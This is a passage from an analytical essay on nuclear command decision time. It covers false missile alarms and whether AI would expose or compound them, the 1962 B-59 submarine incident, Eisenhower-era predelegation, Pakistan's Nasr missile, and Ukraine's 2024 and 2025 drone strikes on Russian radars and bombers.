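The check that worked for Petrov would have failed in Colorado in 1979, when the screens showed as many missiles as expected in a real first strike. The American check would have been less useful to Petrov, because one of his sensors caused the error and the independent one lacked the range. People or software trained to apply only one of these checks would have been vulnerable to the other kind of false alarm.

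In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large scientific rocket launched from Norway. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that a warning had reached him and that he had used his nuclear terminal to talk to the military leadership. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source has confirmed it and some evidence suggests that officials only demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

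### Waiting for the explosion

The Soviet leadership could treat warning this way because it did not plan to launch on warning. In the late 1960s a high-level commission recommended absorbing an attack and then retaliating, and the armed forces built silos, command posts and communications to survive one. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet ones. Geography also made launch on warning hard, because the radars detected incoming missiles too late. After issuing a preliminary command, the leaders would have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig cites a document in which the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive, but enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

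With such a second-strike force, $T$ ends only when the surviving weapons, or the means of giving them orders, are gone. The United States also has submarines at sea, which are hard to find and do not need to fire before the attack arrives. The short deadline in the American timeline therefore comes from a choice about which missiles to use and when, as well as from the speed of the attack. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that a country that gave up its silo-based missiles would no longer have to launch on warning, and so would face less danger from a false alarm. He leaves open whether a country should give them up.

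A country that plans to wait has to invest in backup command posts and a way of passing on authority, because an attack could kill its leaders or cut them off before they give an order. Waiting would also look riskier if an enemy learned to track submarines, and Horowitz in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* links time pressure to how much confidence governments have in their forces. Being ready to launch on warning may also help deter an attack, since an attacker who thinks the silos may be empty by the time its warheads arrive has less reason to target them. Russia's nuclear doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch among the grounds for nuclear use since 2020, and in 2024 Russia extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording may be meant to create uncertainty and that the underlying procedure has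 changed little.

A president can in principle have the option to launch on warning and decline to use it. Brzezinski's reaction in 1979 suggests that declining may be hard, since he had decided to retaliate before anyone had confirmed the attack. The US Congress required a study of ways to give the president more time, which Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*. Some of those who wanted more time feared a launch on false warning.

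### Weapon speed and decision speed

The flash-war scenario fits cyberattacks and short-range exchanges better than intercontinental missile attacks. In a cyberattack or short-range exchange, the weapons act almost at once, so the pace depends on how fast each side decides, and automating those decisions speeds up the whole fight. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, however fast the computers are. If the defender's weapons would survive either way, responding in one minute rather than ten gains little and gives up nine minutes in which another sensor might expose a mistake. People handling the 1979 and 1983 alarms had this incentive to wait and acted on it.

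This is a good reason to doubt that faster software alone would cause a nuclear flash war. But it depends on a missile taking half an hour to arrive, and launching from a submarine near the coast would eliminate most of that time.

A fast conflict between automated systems could also start a slower nuclear one. Two sides' systems might attack each other's networks, and one of the attacks might spread by accident into computers that carry missile warnings or nuclear orders. The side that lost those computers could mistake the loss for the start of a nuclear strike. Its leaders would then have to judge the next alarm with fewer working sensors and more reason to believe it. No such case is on record, but India's drone attacks on Pakistani radars in 2025 had a similar effect on a small scale, since they cut Pakistan's warning of whatever came next. This possibility answers the objection about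 weapon speed, because one fast exchange that reaches the warning system would be enough, even if the missiles were no faster than before.

### Whether AI would expose false alarms

American early warning already uses older, rule-based AI to combine data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop of 30 specialists. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to filter out false missile tracks by their speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

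Depp and Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, argued in 2024 that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving warning and detection. In their 2026 update, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, they judge that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some nuclear uses continue, such as cybersecurity for nuclear communications. They also see modest progress in the November 2024 agreement between China and the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

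Past alarms offer some support for the optimistic case. In 1979, software that compared NORAD's display with the raw satellite and radar data could have flagged the contradiction within seconds. After the chip failure of 1980, NORAD added programs to check its outgoing messages against the data that went into them. More sensors could also have helped. After Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union added a satellite that gave a second view of the same missile field. With both views during the alarm, a computer could have detected that only one showed a launch, and might have reported a faulty reading instead of an attack.

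Herbert Lin, a specialist in technology and security at Stanford University, is more sceptical. He thinks an AI combining all the sensor data in November 1979 would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack for a real one, because a realistic training tape supplies everything the sensors would report in a real attack. In a talk the same year, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) listed this "test tape" problem among those AI cannot fix, since only knowledge from outside the command system would reveal that the data came from a test.

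Brown's memorandum counts against Lin's example. The 1979 test data reached the display without passing through the live sensors, and people found the error by checking those sensors. An AI connected directly to the sensors would have had the same evidence, but one that received only NORAD's processed picture would have been misled, as would anyone looking only at that screen. The general argument still holds, because if false data replaced every input, neither a machine nor a person could detect it by analyzing those inputs. In practice, protection depends on how many separate channels an error or an intruder would have to corrupt, and a fused display can reduce that number if the command posts stop receiving the raw data.

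In a similar Soviet case in January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed an attack from China and set off an alarm at every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

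Depp and Scharre suggest having two AI systems with different algorithms and training data check each other, a safeguard modelled on dual phenomenology. This could catch a flaw in one algorithm. It would not help if both systems received the same training tape, so they would also need separate sensors.

Lin also argues that physics constrains missile warning, and expects AI to bring only marginal benefits there. He is right about the flight time and about radar, because no program can make a radar see over the horizon. Satellites already report within about a minute, which leaves little time to save on detection. Assessment could be shortened more. If software cut it from six minutes to one, the worst case in the table would improve from minus 4 minutes to plus 1, giving the president a minute. The five minutes saved are few compared with a 30-minute flight, but many compared with the time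 the president has left. The workshop's participants thought this gain could be lost, since quick analysis may simply encourage leaders to decide more quickly.

People may also trust a better system too much. Podvig thinks Soviet operators dismissed false alarms partly because they knew their equipment was unreliable. Suppose the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each year, and the system raises two serious false alarms a year. About one alarm in 2,000 is then real. If AI cuts the false alarms to one every 50 years and the system still catches every attack, one alarm in 21 is real. An officer should still think such an alarm is very probably false. But officers would be less likely to share Petrov's scepticism, because the alarm might be the only one of their career and would come from a system with an excellent record.

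Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, worries about errors that build up across many systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he argues that AI tools well outside nuclear command, such as Maven's image recognition or a language model that drafts an intelligence summary, can shape what leaders believe before any alarm sounds. If a briefing rests on ten independent assessments, each right 99 per cent of the time, there is nearly a one in ten chance that at least one is wrong. The leaders might not know that AI had produced any of them, and in a crisis they may have no time to ask. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, so his concern is mainly about the systems around them. He also considered the language models of that time too brittle for such work. They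 have improved a great deal since and should make fewer errors, but their users also have less reason to look for them.

His warning bears on the context Petrov relied on. Petrov had his own view of American intentions, so he could reason that nobody starts a war with five missiles. If he had been receiving AI-written assessments all week that an attack was coming, his view would have been less independent of the alarm, and mistaken assessments could have made a false alarm look like confirmation.

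There are also ways to gain time without software. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing any AI proposal with changes in doctrine or simpler technology that might achieve the same at less risk. Lin's checklist for nuclear uses of AI favours those that leave people time to review the output. Lin also suggests banning anti-satellite weapons, to protect the warning sensors, and missiles that submarines fire on unusually low, fast paths, to lengthen the shortest flights. Faster assessment could give a president about five more minutes, whereas a decision not to launch on warning could give hours, as long as the country's own submarines and a way to communicate with them survive.

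## A nuclear weapon in a local commander's hands: Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962

A country with nuclear weapons on submarines can wait before retaliating, provided its leaders can still communicate with the crews. In October 1962, American forces pursued the Soviet submarine B-59 for hours while its crew had no contact with Moscow. The submarine carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead, and its captain may have come close to using it. He commanded only one submarine and was many ranks below anyone who would normally decide on nuclear war.

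### Signals that felt like an attack

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Kola Peninsula on 1 October for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried one nuclear torpedo with a yield of about 15 kilotons, close to that of the Hiroshima bomb (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). The US Navy, which was blockading Cuba, knew submarines were coming but not that they had nuclear weapons.

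On 23 October Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, told the Navy that if it found a submarine, it should signal the crew to surface and identify themselves. The signal was four or five explosions from practice depth charges the size of hand grenades. Washington sent a description of the procedure to Moscow, but the Soviet captains later told interviewers that they never received it (National Security Archive, 2012).

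On 27 October American destroyers surrounded B-59. Vadim Orlov, who led the boat's radio-intercept team, described what followed in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The batteries were almost flat and only the emergency lights worked. Most compartments were at 45 to 50°C, carbon dioxide was building up, and men on duty fainted one after another. The charges exploded right beside the hull, which Orlov compared to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. After about four hours, a much stronger explosion convinced the crew they were finished.

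The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had been unable to contact the General Staff. According to Orlov, he summoned the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started above them. He then calmed down and consulted Ivan Maslennikov, the boat's political officer, and Vasily Arkhipov, who was travelling on B-59 and was chief of staff of the brigade that included all four submarines. After consulting them, Savitsky decided to surface.

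### Where the accounts conflict

Ryurik Ketov, captain of one of the other submarines, said in a 2012 interview that the dangerous moment came later that night, after B-59 had surfaced. The National Security Archive included his version in a later collection. By his account, Savitsky climbed the conning tower into searchlights and gunfire from low-flying aircraft, concluded that the war had begun, and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

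Arkhipov's only known public account dates from 1997. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the tower and firing more than 300 cannon shells. The searchlights blinded the men on the bridge, so for a moment the captain could not give an order. When he could see again, he saw that the plane was firing past the boat. Arkhipov said that if the captain had dived on instinct after the first burst, nobody below would have asked whether the plane was shooting at the submarine or around it.

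Arkhipov did not mention his own part in the decision or any order to prepare the nuclear torpedo. His silence is weak evidence that there was no such order, because he was openly angry that a newspaper had revealed the incident and thought the article defamed the Soviet navy. Burr and Blanton reported in 2002 that the other submarine captains did not believe Savitsky would have given the order. Ketov was one of those captains, so by 2012 he had either changed his mind or become more willing to talk. He had not been aboard B-59. Two officers who had been aboard also confirmed that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but neither witnessed the exchange on the tower. Savitsky probably gave some such order, but it is uncertain when he gave it and whether anybody began to carry it out.

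### Who could authorise the torpedo

According to the National Security Archive, the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and breached the hull. A 2002 Russian book contradicts this. It says that only a direct order from the Soviet defence minister could authorise the use of a nuclear torpedo, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*.

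An incident on another of the submarines, B-130, supports the stricter rule. Its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, tried to impress the political officer by ordering the crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one. The officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo's security warned him that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates that he did not intend to use it, because the explosion would destroy their own boat too.

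In the best-known version of the B-59 story, three officers had to agree and Arkhipov alone refused. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) says that Maslennikov agreed to the launch, that his approval and Savitsky's would normally have been enough, and that Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be on board. Arms Control Wonk (2010) says the three men had a private pact and voted on whether to use the torpedo. Orlov mentions only a consultation, and neither he nor Arkhipov mentions a vote or a formal veto.

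If the captains remembered their oral instructions correctly, Savitsky had authority to fire once an attack had holed the hull, and the Americans were unknowingly close to meeting that condition. The boat's seals had already torn during the voyage. If a signalling charge had opened a leak, the crew would have found it hard to tell from an attack that had holed the hull.

### Four hours and nobody to ask

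By Orlov's account, B-59 had about four hours, far longer than an American president would have during a missile attack. But Savitsky could not use that time to consult anyone above him. *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea*, by Aleksei Dubivko, captain of B-36, explains that a submarine had to come up to periscope depth to receive a reply from Moscow, and that evading American forces could delay this for hours. When pursuers forced B-36 to the surface, Dubivko reported it to headquarters 48 times before anyone answered. If each attempt took five minutes, 48 of them would take four hours, as long as B-59 spent under the charges. In the time margin, $t_{\text{communicate}}$ alone could use up all of $T$.

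Ketov's version leaves perhaps a couple of minutes. If that is right, the blocked stairway served partly as a firebreak, because it delayed Savitsky until Arkhipov could see what the Americans were doing. The automatic pause in the 2010 stock market crash also helped by interrupting events, but nobody had designed the blockage on B-59 for that purpose.

Being out of contact also left the crews without context. Petrov could reason in 1983 that nobody starts a war with five missiles, but headquarters told the submariners very little, and they pieced the crisis together from American public radio. Dubivko's team heard that the United States was preparing to land in Cuba and was building camps in Florida for Russian prisoners. Arkhipov said they learned how close war had been only when they got home.

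In Orlov's account, surfacing ended the danger, but it was the choice the captains' superiors liked least. A commission investigated whether the captains had breached secrecy. Dubivko heard that Marshal Andrei Grechko, who received their reports at the defence ministry, had said he would rather have sunk than surfaced. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the navy's commander, took the captains' side and forbade anyone to punish them. A human firebreak is less dependable if the officer responsible expects to lose his career for stopping an escalation.

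### Eisenhower's advance authorisations

The American rules giving commanders authority in advance, known as predelegation, are better documented. In 1955 a panel of scientists led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised President Eisenhower that there might be no time to get his approval between detecting Soviet bombers and shooting at them. It recommended "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads" against the bombers, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). Eisenhower granted this authority in April 1956.

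The weapons included the Genie, an unguided rocket that fighters carried, and the Army's Nike-Hercules missile. Air-defence weapons of the 1950s were inaccurate, and a nuclear warhead compensated by destroying aircraft over a much larger area. By 1961 such weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal. The panel thought they would do little harm to people below, because their yields were low and they would explode high up.

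Killian's panel and the argument for a human firebreak both started from a shortage of time, but the panel solved the problem by moving nuclear authority down the chain of command. This satisfied the rule that a human must decide on nuclear use, because a person still decided and the rule doesn't specify that person's rank.

Eisenhower approved broader instructions in late 1959. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists some of the emergencies they covered, such as a missile attack on the United States or a major assault on American forces abroad. Certain commanders, including those of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic, could then respond with nuclear weapons if they had no time or means to reach the president. In some cases they could do so even if the enemy had used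 only conventional weapons. The authority lasted only until they could communicate with the president or his successor.

Eisenhower worried about how far down the chain of command the authority to use nuclear weapons might spread. Giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out," he said in 1958, and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. The instructions also allowed for a strike to be called off. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* has the commander warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

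A 1964 summary by McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, shows that the limits on commanders varied with the target. According to the National Security Archive, commanders could act without consulting the president only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as approaching bombers. Otherwise, a commander had to "make every effort" to reach the president "consistent with the preservation of his command". An attack on American forces overseas did not by itself permit a strike on Soviet territory.

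The words about preserving the command reflect use-or-lose reasoning. A commander who expects the enemy to destroy or capture his nuclear weapons has to fire them first or lose the chance. $T$ then ends when he would lose the weapons, whether or not the president has answered. The same attack may also cut his communications, so he would gain the authority to act alone just as he lost contact with anyone who could correct him.

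On the day Savitsky reportedly called for his torpedo, the American commander of NORAD, General John Gerhart, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether his own advance authority still applied to a bomber raid from Cuba. They told him to use only conventional weapons around Florida, unless a pattern of events elsewhere showed a wider attack. Gerhart had pointed out that most Nike-Hercules units had no conventional warheads. An officer in the Pentagon's war room checked the next day and learned that 34 sites had two conventional warheads each. The Florida unit could follow the order because the Army had sent it 72 missiles with conventional warheads. Most batteries elsewhere would soon have had only nuclear weapons to fire. Enthoven raised this difficulty with mixed forces a few months later, when he proposed keeping conventional and nuclear units apart.

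Johnson publicly denied during the 1964 election campaign that any commander had such authority. The first documents to prove otherwise came out in 1998, and the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* then cited unnamed sources saying that some elements of predelegation still existed. The Republic of Agora (2025) notes that a current Pentagon handbook calls the president "the sole authority for employing U.S. nuclear weapons". That wording leaves open whether any advance authority remains, because a commander with predelegated authority would also be acting on the president's instructions.

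### Requests for battlefield weapons

The United States and NATO largely relied on the opposite procedure for battlefield nuclear weapons. Staff officers near the front planned the strikes, but requests had to go up through successive headquarters to political leaders, and approval had to come back down. The U.S. Army's *FM 101-31-1*, a manual on nuclear employment, was for commanders and staffs as low as brigade. The Army's later *FM 100-30* has corps and higher headquarters nominate targets, while noting that carrying out a strike "has national strategic implications."

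The Army treated chemical weapons differently. Once chemical warfare had begun, the U.S. Army's *Operations* (1976) normally placed authority to use them with a division and occasionally with a brigade. That authority went to the lowest headquarters that was responsible for the whole area the chemicals would affect and able to control their use. This rule assigns authority by the reach of a weapon's effects, without reference to time. By the same test, authority over a nuclear weapon belongs with the national leadership, since even a small one could bring retaliation far outside any division's area.

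The procedure was slow. Suppose a request passes through five headquarters that take two hours each, the political leaders take six hours, and each headquarters needs an hour to pass the approval down. The total is 21 hours. These delays are invented, but commonly quoted estimates for NATO in the 1970s were also about a day. An enemy advancing 30 km a day would move about 26 km in 21 hours, so the commander had to request weapons against targets that did not yet exist. This encouraged commanders to ask early, while the need was still doubtful. Political leaders gained time to think, but they had to decide based on a forecast of the battle.

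Unlike a written procedure, code locks, which the US armed forces call permissive action links, are meant to physically prevent a crew from firing early. A crew cannot arm a locked weapon until it receives the right code, and commanders controlled the release of codes in much the same way as permission to fire. None of the main accounts of B-59 mentions such a lock. If the torpedo had one and the code was in Moscow, Savitsky's order would have had no effect.

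Locks also depend on communications, because a crew that can't receive the code can't use the weapon. For this reason, navies have been reluctant to fit locks on submarines meant to retaliate after a devastating attack. Leaders who fear losing contact may send the codes out early in a crisis, after which the locks give no protection against the crews that hold them.

### Consent by several officers

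When a code from outside may not arrive, a rule can require several people at the scene to agree. On B-59, extra time might have made things worse because heat and carbon dioxide were wearing the crew down. A second officer with standing to object could help immediately. Arkhipov was well placed to object because he held a brigade post and was not responsible for running the boat. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov also had better information because he was still watching the Americans while Savitsky was trying to get below.

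The benefit depends on how independent the officers' errors are. If each officer would wrongly approve a launch one time in ten, and their errors were unrelated, all three would wrongly approve one only one time in 1,000. But people in the same submarine hear the same explosions and breathe the same air. If one crisis in 20 misleads all three at once, the risk cannot fall below one in 20, however careful each officer is. Which officers must consent also matters. If Maslennikov did agree to the launch, a rule requiring only his consent and the captain's would have failed.

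Under such a rule, one death or one stubborn officer could block a legitimate order to retaliate. The rule also does little to prevent accidents. Orlov himself thought an accident involving exhausted men and failing equipment was a greater danger than an unauthorised launch, and in 2022 the presence of several Indian officers did not stop a BrahMos missile from flying into Pakistan.

### Pakistan's Nasr missile

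The same questions arise today over the Nasr, a missile with a range of roughly 60 to 70 km that Pakistan first tested in 2011. Pakistan presents it as a nuclear answer to a rapid attack by Indian armoured forces. Critics argue that a missile with such a short range has to be deployed close to the fighting, where Indian troops could overrun it or aircraft could destroy it. Pakistan might then feel pressure to give local commanders authority to fire. Pakistani officials reply that the National Command Authority controls all the country's nuclear weapons, including the Nasr, and that the weapons have code locks and need more than one person to arm them.

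Outsiders can't check most of this because Pakistan has not published its release procedure. They don't know when warheads would be joined to the launchers, who would hold the codes in the field, or whether authority would pass to a local commander who lost contact with the leadership. Even if Pakistan's assurances about peacetime are accurate, they may reveal little about how it would control the weapons once a war was under way.

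How much time a Nasr crew would have depends on the threat. An armoured force advancing 30 km a day would take a day to reach a launcher 30 km away, which might be long enough for the crew to exchange messages with the leadership. A BrahMos missile would cover the same distance in about 32 seconds. A crew that feared air or missile attack could therefore believe it had to use the weapon or lose it long before Indian tanks came near, though the launcher can move and hide.

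The stakes would be strategic in either case, because India's declared policy is to answer a nuclear attack on its territory, or on its forces anywhere, with massive retaliation. India might not carry out that threat over a single small explosion, but the officer beside the launcher could not treat firing as a battlefield matter. On B-59 an officer from outside the crew was there by chance, but Pakistan could make such an officer a requirement. Even if it let authority pass down when communications failed, it could require the agreement of an officer from outside the missile unit, with separate orders and a separate part of the code.

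## Conventional attacks on nuclear forces: the 2025 drone raid on Russian bombers

A country without nuclear weapons can raise the risk of nuclear war by attacking an opponent's nuclear forces with ordinary explosives. On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones burned bombers that Russia was using to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine and that also belong to its nuclear force. Software reportedly guided some of the drones over the last part of their flight, but people had chosen the target a year and a half earlier.

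### From truck to bomber

The Security Service of Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia and hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins. Russian truck drivers, apparently unaware of what they were carrying, parked the cabins near air bases, and the service opened the roofs by remote control. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the planning took "one year, six months and nine days" (Tyshchenko, *Zelenskyy on Ukrainian operation targeting aircraft in Russia*, 2025). In an address on the evening of the raid, he said that he had authorised it 18 months earlier and that it involved 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators (President of Ukraine, *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory*, 2025).

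The drones hit four bases. The farthest, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. An attack on a fifth base failed when the munitions exploded on the way, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025).

Pilots controlled the drones from outside Russia through Russian mobile phone networks, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Because such a link has a noticeable delay, an open-source autopilot called ArduPilot kept each drone steady and could fly it to preset points while it waited for commands. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* adds that some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route using AI, and that the warhead went off automatically when a drone reached its target.

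Analysts disagree about how much the software did. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* describes drones that found and struck aircraft independently, using AI trained to recognise them. CSIS's other analysis finds no public confirmation of this. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who has built prototypes of small autonomous drones, thinks the released videos show manual control. He notes in *Walking Into Spiderwebs* (2025) that the drones flew at about 10 metres a second, although their frames could reach 40, and that one landed on a bomber's wing. A person steering over a delayed link would fly like that. But a drone that had lost its signal could not have sent back video, so the footage would show manual control even if the Ukrainian account is correct.

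### Twelve aircraft or forty-one

Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers. Janes compared videos with satellite images and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. The destroyed aircraft were seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport. US officials estimated that up to 20 aircraft were hit and about ten destroyed, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, found no evidence that Ukraine had destroyed any Tu-160s, Russia's other type of heavy bomber.

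Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the aircraft were only damaged and that Russia would restore them, according to Reuters' *Russia says it will repair bombers damaged by Ukraine's drones* (2025). The images make that implausible for the worst-hit aircraft. Replacing them will also be slow, because Russia builds only about one strategic bomber a year. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports significant delays in upgrading the bomber force.

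The raid did little to reduce Russia's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because that ability depends on land-based and submarine-launched missiles. According to CSIS, bombers account for 586 of Russia's roughly 2,832 strategic warheads. President Putin told President Trump that Russia would respond, but CSIS saw no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture.

Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, attributes Russia's restraint to how it had used the bombers. Russia had fired conventional cruise missiles from them in Syria and then in Ukraine, which made them conventional weapons in practice. Starchak concludes that attacking them no longer risks nuclear retaliation. One war is limited evidence for that conclusion, and he also asks where the red line for losing nuclear weapons carriers now is.

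### What Russia's doctrine allows

Russia had revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) says the president may consider nuclear use under several conditions, including an attack on critical state or military infrastructure, "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". CSIS judges that the raid met this condition. One could argue otherwise, because Russia's missiles and submarines could still have responded without the lost bombers.

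In 2024, Russia added a condition about a massive launch of air and space weapons, which covers drones only if they cross the Russian border. Ukraine's drones crossed it as smuggled cargo and took off inside Russia, so the wording does not fit them well. The doctrine also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state takes part or supports it. That provision could apply if Moscow believed that Washington had helped.

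Meeting one of the doctrine's conditions does not commit Russia to using nuclear weapons. The president decides, and the doctrine lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among its principles, so even an attacker who had studied the text closely would have to guess how Russia would react.

### Eighteen months and ten seconds

The planning period Zelenskyy gave was about 555 days. If a truck was 3 km from the aircraft, a drone flying at 10 metres a second would have needed five minutes to reach them, and the last 100 metres would have taken ten seconds. Any autonomous guidance operated within those minutes.

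Guidance software could affect whether a drone hit a bomber and which one it hit, but it had no part in the decision to attack Russian nuclear bombers. If pilots had steered every drone to the end, the Russian government would have seen the same aircraft burning at the same bases. Klare and Liang propose that autonomous weapons shut down when they lose contact with their controllers. That might have saved a few bombers, but the drones that kept their signal would still have attacked Russia's nuclear force.

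Some danger remains in the final seconds. A drone that missed a parked bomber and hit a store of nuclear warheads would have alarmed Moscow far more, even though the impact would be very unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion. Planners can reduce that danger beforehand by limiting where the drones may fly and what they may attack.

The raid satisfied the rule that a human should decide wherever there is time. The decision was the head of state's, and he approved the raid after having many months to consider it. He had strong military reasons, since Russia was using these bombers in its missile attacks on Ukraine. A human firebreak makes somebody responsible for weighing the risk of escalation, but that person may reasonably decide to accept that risk.

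### The warning radars at Armavir and Orsk

A year earlier, Ukraine had attacked Russia's missile-warning radars, which bear more directly than bombers on a Russian decision to use nuclear weapons. On 22 May 2024 its drones struck a radar site at Armavir, east of Crimea, and within days they attacked another at Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one radar at Armavir but showed none to the radar at Orsk.

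A Ukrainian intelligence source said the radar sites monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. James Acton, a physicist and nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calculated that they could do so only to a small extent. The Armavir radar faced south, away from most of Ukraine, and the earth's curvature meant it could help detect ballistic missiles only over a narrow area that included Crimea. The Orsk radar faced Kazakhstan and western China. In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, Acton (2024) suggests that Ukraine may have wanted to help its American-supplied ATACMS missiles get through to Crimea, but notes that they were already doing so.

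The radars mattered less to the war than the bombers did, but more to Russia's nuclear decisions, because losing one makes it harder for Russian leaders to check a satellite alarm. Acton thinks Russia had enough overlapping coverage to limit the harm, but worries that Moscow could expect further attacks. A government that doubts its warning system may put its forces on higher alert, or launch on a false alarm for fear that it could not launch later.

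The United States complained to Ukraine about the strikes. Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical" response and accused Washington of failing to prevent them. Acton attributes the disagreement between Washington and Kyiv to their different interests. Ukraine was fighting for its existence and would accept some added risk of Russian nuclear use, while the United States had less to gain from the attacks and could be drawn into a nuclear war. A rule requiring a human to make the decision cannot settle whose interests that person should consider.

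### Inadvertent escalation and entanglement

During the Cold War, the political scientist Barry Posen warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Posen, 1982) that the pressures of a large conventional war could drive leaders towards decisions "they neither intend nor wish to make". His later book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992), treats such pressure as something that naturally accompanies conventional fighting. The danger can arise even if no weapon malfunctions and no leader wants a nuclear war, because commanders who attack airfields, radars and submarines for ordinary military reasons also damage forces that the enemy needs for nuclear retaliation.

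This is more likely when conventional and nuclear forces are entangled, meaning that they share bases, sensors, satellites or communications. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike on a shared system that is meant to disable only its conventional function. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, he gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which watch for nuclear missiles but also detect conventional ones and so help missile defences in Europe. In a war there, Russia might attack the satellites to get its conventional missiles past those defences.

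American officials might conclude that Russia was blinding them before a nuclear strike, a mistake Acton (2018) calls misinterpreted warning. Because the mistake is about motive, Russia could in principle prevent it by convincing Washington that its aim was conventional, but few governments would believe such a message during a war.

The same attack could cause escalation even if Washington understood the motive. The United States plans to limit the damage of a nuclear war by finding the enemy's mobile missiles and intercepting those it fires. Both tasks depend on satellites and other sensors. If Russia was steadily destroying them, the United States might fear that it could no longer limit the damage by the time the war turned nuclear. Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes this as the closing of the "damage-limitation window". A brief from the Belfer Center suggests that Washington might then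 use a few nuclear weapons to frighten its opponent into backing down or, less probably, try to disarm it.

Acton's third mechanism, crisis instability, is use-or-lose pressure on a country's whole nuclear force. It depends heavily on plans made in peacetime. He wrote in 2019 that China appeared to be considering a plan to launch its missiles while under attack. If China adopted such a plan, an American strike on a shared Chinese radar would threaten its ability to carry the plan out.

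These mechanisms limit what we can conclude from Russia's restraint towards Ukraine. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders could not have mistaken its raids for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. To fear a nuclear strike, they would have had to suspect the United States, and CSIS finds that the Kremlin has reacted more forcefully when it perceived Western support for an attack. The same raid would have been much more alarming if an American officer had ordered it.

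### An interceptor that looks like an anti-satellite weapon

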